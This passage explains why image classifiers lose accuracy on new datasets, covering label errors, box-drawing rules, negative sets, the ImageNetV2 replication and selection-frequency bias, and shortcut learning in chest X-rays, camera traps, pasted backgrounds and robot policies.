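If EVA-02 counts as the native model and GPT-5.4 as an imported one, changing the labels shrinks the shortfall from 18.8 points to 13.7, so about a quarter of it came from the original labels. In an earlier stage of the same project, covering 625 classes, Kisel and colleagues found that the gap between EVA-02 and the best multimodal model, GPT-4o, fell from 13.7 points to 7.7. In that stage they left out most of the wild animals that are hard to identify and counted every answer as correct for images without a valid class, which tends to help the weaker model more.

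EVA-02 gains so little partly because it has learned some of the original labeling mistakes. For 4,150 images, the annotators rejected the original label and chose others. EVA-02's correct predictions on the remaining images are too few to account for its score on the original labels, so it must have predicted the rejected label for at least 33% of the 4,150 relabeled images. Some rejected labels may have been correct, because the annotators were not wildlife experts.

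Label errors are especially common in test sets made of images that networks get wrong. About half of ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult images, comes from ImageNet. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) compared the labels of 5,464 of these images with ReImageNet and found that 32% of the images had no correct label. A low score on ImageNet-Hard is therefore partly due to wrong labels.

Wrong labels explain much less of the drop in accuracy on ObjectNet, the set of household photographs. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* estimates that at least 436 of the 18,574 ObjectNet images in the shared classes are mislabelled, based on how often two models agree with each other but not with the label. This assumes that such agreement is equally reliable on ImageNet and ObjectNet, which is doubtful because ObjectNet is harder. But 436 is only about 2% of the images, and even several times as many errors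 could not account for a 40-point drop.

### Rules for drawing boxes

Annotators who draw boxes also have to decide which objects to box. The first ReImageNet rule, to box everything visible, made the result depend on how closely each annotator looked. Some objects were only a few dozen pixels in size and recognisable only from their surroundings. The team then limited the task to objects that a person notices at once. They also decided to draw one box around five or more objects of the same class, and to mark toys, drawings and reflections as special cases.

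Two teams can reasonably label the same image differently. If a detector has learned to box each sheep separately, but the target dataset has one box around a flock of twelve, the detector gets twelve false positives and one miss unless the scoring allows for groups.

How tightly annotators draw their boxes also affects measured accuracy. Suppose a detector draws a box of 100 by 100 pixels exactly around an object, but the target dataset's annotators leave a margin of 10 pixels on every side. Their box is 120 by 120 pixels, so the overlap is 10,000/14,400, or 69%. This satisfies the PASCAL rule but passes only the four lowest of the ten thresholds that Chakraborty and colleagues used. A detector that found every object in this way, with no false alarms, would have an mAP of 0.40. Matching labels by meaning would not recover any of that loss.

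### What counts as "not a car"

To train a car detector, a developer also needs examples of things that are not cars, called the negative set. The world contains far more kinds of these things than any dataset can hold, so Torralba and Efros tested whether each dataset's negative set was representative.

In "Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias" (2011), Torralba and Efros trained a detector on each of six datasets and tested it twice on objects from the same dataset. The negative examples came from that dataset in the first test and from all six combined in the second. Only the source of the negatives changed, so any fall in average precision comes from the detector mistaking unfamiliar things for the object.

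| Dataset | Cars, own negatives | Cars, pooled negatives | People, own negatives | People, pooled negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 67.6 | 53.8 | 67.4 | 52.2 |
| LabelMe | 62.4 | 51.3 | 68.6 | 58.0 |
| PASCAL | 56.3 | 47.1 | 53.8 | 42.6 |
| ImageNet | 60.5 | 65.2 | 60.4 | 63.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 100 | 100 |
| MSRC | 74.5 | 70.0 | 76.7 | 71.5 |

For cars, average precision fell by 20% on SUN09, 18% on LabelMe and 16% on PASCAL. It did not fall on Caltech-101 and rose by 8% on ImageNet. Torralba and Efros suggest that ImageNet's negatives were already varied, while Caltech-101 and MSRC were too easy. They say MSRC showed no drop, but their table lists falls of 6% for cars and 7% for people.

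These tests are as noisy as the earlier detection tests, so the changes of 3 to 5 points on ImageNet and MSRC could be due to chance. The falls on the other three datasets are more convincing because they are larger and appear for both objects. Averaged over the six datasets, the AP for cars fell by 5.9 points, compared with 27.6 when Torralba and Efros changed the cars as well as the negatives. The pool probably understates the effect of unfamiliar negatives, since it included each dataset's own negatives.

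Better features don't remove this problem. When Tommasi and colleagues tested their cow models with negatives from the source dataset instead of the target, the MSRC model improved, and the SUN model's mean AP on the other datasets rose from 16 to 27. The PASCAL model's score fell slightly, from 41 to 38, so its own negatives were no easier than the unfamiliar ones.

A representative negative set may still be too small. Torralba and Efros give the example of boats, which nearly always appear on water. Suppose a training set has 100 photographs of boats, all on water, and 1,000 photographs without boats, of which five show water. A classifier that detects only water is right on 1,095 of the 1,100 images, or 99.5%. On a target dataset with 100 photographs of boats on water and 500 of empty water, it labels all 600 as boats, so its precision is 17%.

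If 300 of the 1,000 negatives had shown empty water, the same classifier would have made 300 mistakes in training, and the learning algorithm would have favoured a rule that uses the boat itself. Only five such negatives barely test whether water is enough. Torralba and Efros did not measure how often this happens, because that would require a huge, unbiased set of labelled negatives.

Models trained on image–text pairs have no negative set in this sense. CLIP learned to match each image to its own text, with the other texts in the same batch as negatives, but nobody chose those texts to test a particular cue. If the alternatives to a harbour photograph's caption are about cats, cakes and cars, the model can find the right one by recognising water alone. It needs other cues only when the batch also contains texts about empty lakes or beaches. Some negatives are also false, because a text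 written for one photograph may describe another equally well. It is still unclear how far the large number of texts makes up for these problems.

When a multimodal model is tested on multiple-choice questions, the wrong answers play a role similar to that of negative examples. Kisel and colleagues gave models questions with four possible answers. Accuracy was 10 to 15% lower when the wrong answers were classes that a strong network tends to confuse with the right one than when they were chosen at random. With random wrong answers, a model may only have to pick "boat" over "cat", "cake" and "car", which doesn't test whether it can tell a boat from a pier.

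## Why a faithful copy of a test set still gives lower scores

The datasets compared so far differ in several ways, including where their images came from and how people labelled them. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to remove all of these differences by building new test sets for two famous datasets, repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model they tested scored lower on the new test sets than on the originals.

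### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 is a dataset of very small photographs in ten classes. Its makers took the images from a larger collection called Tiny Images and paid students to check the labels. Recht and colleagues selected new images from Tiny Images, matching CIFAR-10's mix of search keywords within each class. Two of them, both graduate students, then took the role of the original labellers and followed the original instructions. This produced a set of 2,000 new images, now known as CIFAR-10.1. The team first reported on it in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018), which gave accuracy drops of 4% to 10%.

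ImageNetV2 is a copy of ImageNet's validation set, the usual test set, made with new images. It has ten images for each of the 1,000 classes. The photographs again came from Flickr and were uploaded in a similar period to the originals. Workers on Mechanical Turk picked out the ones that matched each class from grids of 48 candidates.

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. These are some of the results, in per cent:

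| Model | Original test set | New test set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | |
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment (the best model) | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 |
| Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| **ImageNet** | | | |
| PNASNet (the best model) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
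| Fisher vectors (not a deep network) | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 |

With five guesses per image, the best ImageNet model scores 96% on the original test set and 90% on the copy. The winning entries in the ImageNet contest reached 89% in 2013 and 93% in 2014, so the drop equals about five years of progress.

### Chance, overfitting or different images

Let *S* be the original test set and *S′* the new one, and let *D* and *D′* be the distributions they came from. If A is a model's accuracy, the drop splits into three parts:

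A(*S*) − A(*S′*) = [A(*S*) − A(*D*)] + [A(*D*) − A(*D′*)] + [A(*D′*) − A(*S′*)]

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap. Researchers had chosen models and settings by their scores on *S* for almost ten years, so those scores may overstate accuracy on fresh images from the same distribution. The second bracket is the distribution gap, which is any systematic difference between the old and new images. The third is the generalisation gap, which is purely sampling error because no model was developed using *S′*.

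Sampling error is far too small to explain the drop. With 10,000 images, a 95% confidence interval extends at most 1 point on either side of the measured accuracy, and a 99.99% interval at most 2. The 11.3-point drop for ResNet-152 is more than 20 standard errors.

Overfitting to the old test set is harder to rule out, because nobody can observe A(*D*) directly. Recht and colleagues looked for its usual symptom instead. Later models are the product of more rounds of tuning on the same images, so if tuning had produced the gains, the later models should have gained little or nothing on the new images. That did not happen. The ranking of models barely changed: PNASNet fell from first place to third on ImageNet, and most of the other models in their summary table moved by no more than one place. The new accuracy also followed a straight line:

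new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the old images, so the line gives 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7% for the new ones. Its measured accuracy was 67.0%. The 95% confidence interval for the slope is 1.07 to 1.19, so a model that scored one point higher on the old images tended to score slightly more than one point higher on the new ones. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69.

The line fails for the weakest models. It predicts 18.8% for the Fisher vectors, which scored 24.1%. Recht and colleagues got a better fit after converting each accuracy with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. This scale, called the probit scale, puts 50% at 0, 84% at about 1 and 98% at about 2. They also offered a simple model of how such a fit could arise. Each image has a difficulty τ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and a model with skill *s* gets it right with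 probability Φ(*s* − τ). Averaged over the images, its accuracy is

A = Φ((*s* − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, every model's accuracy falls by the same amount on the probit scale. "Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" presents this as an illustration, not as the true explanation, but it matches the paper's results well. The best and worst CIFAR-10 models in the table both fall by 0.45, and the four ImageNet models fall by between 0.31 and 0.36.

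A fixed distance on the probit scale corresponds to fewer percentage points as accuracy approaches 100%, so we would expect a slope above 1 if the new images were harder for every model by the same amount. Such a slope doesn't show that better models cope better with harder images, and it could mask a little overfitting. If PNASNet had dropped only as far on the probit scale as AlexNet did, it would have scored 73.7% on the new images instead of 72.2%. The newest ImageNet models could therefore have a point or two of extra overfitting, but nowhere near eleven points.

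Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that tuning could have inflated every model's score by about the same amount. Their data can't rule this out, because the ranking and the slope would be the same. Testing for it would require images from exactly the original distribution, such as a second test set that the makers of ImageNet had split off at random and kept hidden. As far as Recht and colleagues know, no such set exists for either dataset.

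That leaves the distribution gap as the leading explanation. The researchers also tried retuning the models and training on part of the new test set, which is the closest thing here to a native model. Neither explained the size of the drop. If training on the new images doesn't help much, they are probably harder and not just unfamiliar, though a few thousand images is a small training set.

### How the admission rule changes the score

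Recht and colleagues suspected that the lower scores came from the step in which people decide which candidate images to keep. At least ten workers saw each image, and its selection frequency is the share who selected it for the proposed class. An image that every worker selects as a throne usually shows an obvious throne, while one that six in ten select may show an odd-looking throne or just an ornate chair.

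They mixed original ImageNet images into the same grids, so they could measure selection frequencies for both datasets. They built three versions of the new test set from the same pool of candidates. For MatchedFrequency, they matched ImageNet's distribution of selection frequencies in each class. If 40% of ImageNet's goldfish images had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish images came from that range. For Threshold0.7, they took images with a frequency of at least 0.7, and for TopImages, they took the ten images with the highest frequency in each class. They checked all three sets by hand and removed wrong labels.

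| Version | Mean selection frequency | Mean change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The drops of 11 to 14 points are for MatchedFrequency, the version people usually mean by "ImageNetV2". On TopImages, the models do slightly better than on ImageNet. The source, classes and models are the same in all three rows, so changing the admission rule alone shifts accuracy by about 14 points. That is about the same as the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and the models built to match it.

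The first row is puzzling, however, because ImageNet's own images had a mean selection frequency of 0.71 in this experiment, so MatchedFrequency should have been very slightly easier than the original. Recht and colleagues suggested that small differences in how people annotated the images were responsible, but could not say which.

### Matching on noisy votes

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) offers a more specific explanation. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of an image's true selection frequency, the share of all possible annotators who would select it. Matching two datasets on these estimates does not match them on the true values.

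Suppose every image has a true frequency of either 0.6 or 0.8. A 0.8 image has a 30% chance of getting exactly eight votes out of ten, and a 0.6 image has a 12% chance. If a collection has equal numbers of both, 71% of its eight-vote images are 0.8 images, and the average true frequency of those eight-vote images is 0.74. If three quarters of the collection are 0.6 images, only 45% of the eight-vote images are 0.8 images, and the average is 0.69.

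ImageNet resembles the first collection because its makers had already thrown out most of the doubtful images, while the new candidates from Flickr resemble the second. Anyone who replaces an eight-vote ImageNet image with an eight-vote candidate therefore tends to get a harder image, even though no annotator made a systematic mistake. The difference can't be seen in the existing votes, since both images have eight. In a second round of ten votes, however, such ImageNet images would average 7.4 votes and the candidates 6.9.

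Using more annotators reduces the problem. For images with 32 votes out of 40, the true averages in the same two collections are 0.795 and 0.786. Engstrom and colleagues derived a formula for a simple case in which the frequencies follow beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If the candidates follow Beta(α, β), the original dataset follows Beta(α + 1, β), and each image has *n* annotators, then a share *n*/(*n* + α + β) of the matched copy has the intended distribution, and the rest has the same distribution as the unfiltered pool. With α = β = 2, that share is 71% for ten annotators and 91% for 40.

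In a new round of votes to check the real datasets, 40 annotators judged each image in ImageNetV2 and in a subset of ImageNet. The mean selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. ImageNetV2 was now 4.5 points lower, although it had been 2 points higher in the original votes.

Both new figures are well above the old ones of 71% and 73%, so the two experiments were not identical. Engstrom and colleagues had paid more, admitted only workers with a good record, and put more ImageNet images in each grid. They argue that this shouldn't favour either dataset, because the workers couldn't tell which images came from which. But they also went back to the original votes, where the change of workers plays no part, and found three signs of the same bias:

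- When they repeated the matching with five votes per image instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 points to 14.
- When they matched on five votes and kept the others aside, the copy's mean frequency was 0.71 on the votes used for matching but 0.69 on the others. ImageNet's was 0.71 on both.
- When they first removed the least convincing candidates, using separate votes, and then matched as before, accuracy on the copy was about 3 points higher. Its measured selection frequency was almost the same.

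The second result is smaller than the 4.5-point difference in the new votes, but it is the most direct evidence for the mechanism because the only thing that changes is whether a vote had already been used to choose the image.

### How much of the drop remains

Engstrom and colleagues then asked what accuracy on ImageNetV2 would be if its true selection frequencies matched ImageNet's. If *g*(*s*) is a model's accuracy on ImageNetV2 images with true frequency *s*, and *p*₁(*s*) is the density of that frequency in ImageNet, the corrected accuracy is

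∫ *g*(*s*) *p*₁(*s*) d*s*

This is importance weighting again, but the weights depend on selection frequency instead of the whole image. The true frequencies are unknown, so the researchers estimated the integral in several ways.

| Correction | Remaining drop, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 |
| Reweighting by 5 votes per image | 8.5 |
| Reweighting by 10 votes | 7.3 |
| Reweighting by 40 votes | 5.7 |
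| 40 votes with the jackknife | 4.6 |
| Fitted model of the true frequencies | 3.6 |

The first three corrections treat the measured frequencies as exact, so they suffer from the bias they are meant to remove, and the remaining drop keeps shrinking as the number of votes increases. The jackknife estimates what the drop would be with an unlimited number of annotators. It recomputes the result with one annotator left out at a time, measures how much the result changes, and extrapolates from that. This assumes that the bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of annotators. The plotted estimates curve slightly away from that pattern, in a direction that suggests the jackknife corrects too little.

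For the last estimate, Engstrom and colleagues assumed that the true frequencies in each dataset follow a mixture of three beta distributions, that each image's votes are independent draws with its true frequency as the probability, and that accuracy is a smooth function of true frequency. They fitted these curves to the observed votes and the models' answers, then calculated the integral. The remaining drop was 3.6 ± 1.5 points, out of an original 11.7 ± 1.0. On this estimate, the noisy matching accounts for 8.1 points, about 70% of the drop.

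The margin of 1.5 points covers sampling variation but not the possibility that the assumed curves are wrong, although the result held up when Engstrom and colleagues varied the number of free parameters. The model also treats annotators as interchangeable, though some click on more images than others regardless of what the pictures show. Engstrom and colleagues expect that allowing for this would explain still more of the drop. They also suggest that the remainder may not be a failure of the classifiers, because the ImageNet images had been selected by the original annotators and then scored well again with new ones years later, while the ImageNetV2 images had been judged only by the later standard.

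The 6 points that disappear with 40 votes and no extrapolation are the safest part of the result. The further 2 points depend on the model used for frequencies that nobody has observed. The evidence is therefore strong that around half of the drop comes from images that fewer people agree about, and reasonable that more than two thirds does.

The correction also affects the argument about overfitting. For the models that Engstrom and colleagues used, it lowered the slope from 1.13 to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09. The corrected slope still gives no sign of diminishing returns, but it no longer suggests that later models gained more on the new images than on the old ones. Some of the remaining 3.6-point drop could be due to overfitting that affects all models equally.

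### Images with several right answers

In a later reanalysis, *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) attribute much of the drop to scoring. They tested 315 networks on both datasets. With the usual single label per image, accuracy was 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2. When any valid label counted as correct, the drop was 0 to 11 points, and 78 of the networks lost less than 1 point. They explain this by the larger share of images with more than one valid label in ImageNetV2, about 48% compared with 16% in ImageNet.

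Those two percentages come from different relabelling projects, so the comparison is doubtful. The ImageNet labels come from Beyer and colleagues (2020). The ImageNetV2 labels come from *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), which found two labels in 23.85% of the images and more than two in 24.03%. Annotators who search more thoroughly find more labels in any dataset, as the ReImageNet annotators did with ImageNet's own images. If the ImageNetV2 annotators were simply more generous, their labels would raise accuracy on ImageNetV2 and artificially shrink the drop.

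Anzaku and colleagues also used a stricter score. If an image has *k* valid labels, they compared the network's top *k* answers with all *k* labels. They averaged the results separately for images with one label, two labels and so on, and then averaged those averages. The drop on this measure was 0 to 6 points. But the last step gives a few hundred images with many labels as much weight as tens of thousands with one. It also cancels any difference between the two test sets in how common multi-label images are, so the drop is smaller partly because of how the score is calculated.

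A fairer test needs the same people to relabel both datasets. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), who include all four builders of ImageNetV2, did this in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Three people marked as right or wrong the 182,597 distinct answers that 72 networks had given on 40,683 images from the two datasets. Anzaku and colleagues report that, in 1,000 images from each dataset, this project found several valid labels for 30.0% of ImageNet images and 34.4% of ImageNetV2 images, a much smaller difference than 16% against 48%. With these labels, the networks still lost 5 to 8 points on ImageNetV2. Single labels therefore seem to exaggerate the drop, but not to cause most of it.

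### People on the same images

If ImageNetV2 contains harder images, people might do worse on it too. Shankar and colleagues tested this with five people, all co-authors of the paper. They practised on other ImageNet images, wrote a guide to easily confused classes, and then labelled 1,000 images from each dataset in random order. While labelling, they could look at the guide and at 100 training images per class. An answer counted as correct if it matched any valid label.

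| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 |
| FixRes, trained on a billion extra images | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.8 |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 0.8 |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | −0.5 |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 0.9 |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 0.7 |

The people lost half a point on average. With 1,000 images per dataset, a real drop of 1 or 2 points could easily have gone unnoticed, but a drop as large as the networks' would have shown up. Persons A, B and C had seen all the images during the relabelling, and waited at least six months before starting to practise. D and E had not seen them, and their results were much the same. Recht and colleagues had also found no significant difference for people on CIFAR-10, even when people were tested on the new images that were hardest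 for the models.

These results are compatible with those of Engstrom and colleagues because the two experiments measured different things. Selection frequency measures how readily crowd workers accept an image while scanning a grid of 48. The five labellers spent a median of 26 seconds on each image and up to 40 minutes on some, so they could work out many pictures that a hurried worker would skip. Their timings provide slight evidence of this. The median labelling time was a minute or less for 756 of the ImageNet images, but for only 714 of the ImageNetV2 images. On these quicker images, the drop was 3.9 points instead of 5.9 for FixRes, and 7.2 instead of 8.4 for ResNet-50.

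Noisy matching can therefore explain how harder images got into the copy, but not why the networks get them wrong when careful people don't. The difference is clearest for the 590 classes of inanimate objects, which don't require telling similar dog breeds apart. Each of the five people was right on at least 96% of these images in both datasets, while FixRes fell from 95.0% on the original to 89.1% on the copy.

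## How models come to rely on cues that do not transfer

A network can fail on an image that people recognise easily if it has learned to rely on a shortcut instead of the object. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the source dataset but not in the target dataset, such as the background of a photograph or the make of an X-ray machine. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue that many seemingly unrelated failures of neural networks come from learning shortcuts.

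### Why training rewards any predictive cue

Training adjusts a model to lower its average loss on the source images. For classifiers, the loss is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If a model uses some features *z* of the image, the lowest average loss it can reach is the conditional entropy *H*(*y* | *z*). Using another cue *c* as well lowers this by

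*H*(*y* | *z*) − *H*(*y* | *z*, *c*) = *I*(*y*; *c* | *z*) ≥ 0

The right side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the cue reveals about the label beyond what *z* already reveals. It is zero only if the cue adds nothing. It does not depend on why the cue predicts the label, so a metal marker in the corner of an X-ray is as useful as a shadow on the lung if it is equally informative.

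Suppose two hospitals each contribute 1,000 chest X-rays. At hospital A, 30% of the patients have a disease, and at hospital B, 2% do. A model that uses nothing in the images can predict the overall rate of 16% for every patient, which gives an average loss of 0.44. A model that only recognises the hospital predicts 30% or 2%, and its average loss is 0.35. Training therefore rewards recognising the hospital, even though doing so uses no information about the patient's lungs.

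To find this second model's AUC, count the pairs of an ill and a healthy patient that it ranks correctly, with each tie counting as half. There are 320 ill and 1,680 healthy patients, which makes 537,600 pairs:

| Ill patient from | Healthy patient from | Pairs | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 294,000 | Correct |
| B | A | 14,000 | Wrong |
| Same hospital as the healthy patient | Either | 229,600 | Tied |

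The AUC is (294,000 + 114,800)/537,600, or 0.76. Inside either hospital, every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.5.

Testing the model on a random held-out fifth of the X-rays would not reveal the problem, because those images have the same two disease rates and the AUC is again about 0.76. Using the hospital as a cue is reasonable within the pooled data, since the same faint shadow is more likely to mean disease where the disease is more common. The model fails at a third hospital, where having a scanner like A's does not indicate how many patients are ill.

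In a simpler demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller, so shape, position or size alone was enough to separate the two classes. The network learned to use position. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the positions changed. Test pictures with the original arrangement could not have shown which cue it was using, because all three cues give the same answer on those pictures.

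### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The hospital example is a simplified version of a real case. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 1.2% of the NIH images, 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai and 1.0% of those from Indiana. They trained the same type of network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both, and kept Indiana as an outside test. These are the AUCs on patients held out from training:

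| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | Both pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on data from both hospital systems scores very high on the pooled test set. But within each system, it is no better than the network trained only on that system's data, apart from a difference of 0.003 at Mount Sinai. Its pooled score is high because most pairs of an ill and a healthy patient in that set come from different systems, and ranking patients by hospital system alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

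A separate network correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One strong clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify its source.

To test whether the pneumonia networks used information about the hospital, Zech and colleagues varied how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When the two sites had equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on pooled test data and 0.732 on data from Indiana, which was not in the training sets. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC was 0.899 on pooled data and 0.641 in Indiana. With the rates reversed, it was 0.849 on pooled data and 0.683 in Indiana.

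The rise on pooled data is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue, but the evidence that this made them worse elsewhere is weaker. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730). In the main experiment, the network trained on both hospital systems had the highest AUC in Indiana, although that difference could be due to chance too. A shortcut can inflate a model's held-out score without making it worse than the alternatives at a new site.

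Training on data from a single hospital does not avoid the problem. Another network correctly identified whether each of the 6,254 portable X-rays in a test came from Mount Sinai's wards or its emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

Other cues may work at many hospitals but not help doctors make a diagnosis. Zech and colleagues note that NIH images of a collapsed lung often show the chest tube used to treat it. A network that relies on the tube might score well on other hospitals' archives but would miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

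### What COVID-19 models used

Early COVID-19 datasets had a more extreme version of the same problem, because the positive and negative images came from different sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) copied this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their first dataset had 408 positive X-rays, mostly taken from figures in scientific papers, and more than 100,000 negative ones from NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore perfectly predicted the disease in that dataset.

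The networks did very well on held-out images from this dataset. On a second dataset, from the Valencia region of Spain, they lost half of their predictive performance (presumably measured as the gain over random guessing). Networks trained on the Valencian images also did well on their own held-out images and badly on the first dataset. The Valencian positives and negatives were more alike in origin than those in the first dataset, but the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, in different periods.

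DeGrave and colleagues edited the X-rays to see which cues mattered. X-rays carry a marker that shows the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the sources of the COVID-positive and COVID-negative images. Swapping the markers between one positive and one negative image multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. In another image, moving the patient's shoulders to the top of the frame, where they tended to be in the positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. These results come from individual images, so they show that a marker can determine the model's answer but not how often it does.

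DeGrave and colleagues also tested whether model complexity or a different definition of a positive case explained the drop, and found that neither did. Simpler models, including a logistic regression on fixed features, generalised no better. The drop also persisted when they counted a Valencian X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

A test at another hospital can miss shortcuts that exist in both places. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back or back to front, both on images from their own dataset and on outside images. Either could be a shortcut in both datasets if it correlates with the disease in both. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This is a plausible inference, because they measured the half of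 the performance that disappeared on outside images but not how much of the other half came from shared shortcuts.

Better-matched collections can avoid some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four COVID-19 datasets for two shortcuts, image sharpness and contrast. It found both in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, and neither in the other three, which medical professionals had curated. Those three could still contain other shortcuts.

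### Familiar animals in unfamiliar places

Photographs of animals offer a test without photographers. Camera traps are fixed cameras that take a picture when something warm or moving passes, so the background stays nearly the same and nobody chooses the shot. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 images from 20 camera sites in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal. They trained classifiers on ten of the sites, using pictures taken on even-numbered days. They then tested them on pictures from odd-numbered days at the same sites and on pictures from nine new sites. These are the error rates when every image contains an animal:

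| Input | Familiar sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Only the box around the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping halves the gap, from 22 points to 11, which suggests that much of it comes from the surroundings. But cropping also makes the task easier, as it did with ObjectNet, and the relative rise in errors is larger with crops (140%) than with whole images (115%).

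Each site also has its own mix of species, so the background predicts the animal just as a hospital predicts disease. The overall mix of species was similar at familiar and new sites, which makes label shift an unlikely explanation for the gap. Adding more training images from the same sites helped little. Accuracy on crops from new sites was 80.6% with a quarter of the training images from each site, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them.

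Detecting animals transferred to new sites better than identifying their species. Detectors scored an mAP of about 77 at familiar sites and 71 at new ones, and the gap almost disappeared when they used several frames taken in quick succession. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, therefore propose running a general animal detector first and training a classifier on a smaller set of labelled images from the new region. A new region can be harder than a new site because it may contain species that were not in the original classifier's training data.

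### Separating objects from backgrounds

New camera sites differ in lighting and viewpoint as well as background. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, isolated the background by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. They grouped the images into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, so random guessing would be right 11% of the time. Networks trained on backgrounds alone classified about 40 to 50% of ordinary photographs correctly.

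Xiao and colleagues also tested networks that had trained on complete photographs. These are the accuracies of two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on all of ImageNet and one on only the nine classes:

| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
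| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The difference between the second and third rows is the right measure of reliance on the background, because both sets contain pasted objects and the damage from cutting and pasting largely cancels out. For the ImageNet network, this difference is 6 points, although its accuracy falls by 20 points from the original photographs to the random backgrounds. For the nine-class network, the difference is 14 points. The nine-class network therefore depends on backgrounds more than twice as much, even though the two networks are equally accurate on the original photographs. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why the networks differ. Their preliminary tests did not support ImageNet's larger size or finer classes as the cause.

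They also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network name the background's class instead of the object's. This measures vulnerability, not how often users would see such errors, since few photographs have backgrounds chosen to mislead. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) also uses cut-out objects, placing them on black, white and random-noise backgrounds, which helps check whether a result depends on one artificial background.

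### Robots and fragmented training collections

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* that combining many separately collected datasets can create shortcuts, even though the added variety might be expected to remove them. They studied models that control a robot using camera images and a written instruction. Many such models train on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million recorded robot episodes from many separate projects. Each project tends to have its own rooms, camera positions and tasks, with very little overlap between projects. In one simulated test, three models told to put a spoon on a towel all went to pick up a Coke can instead, a task that occurs in only one part of the collection.

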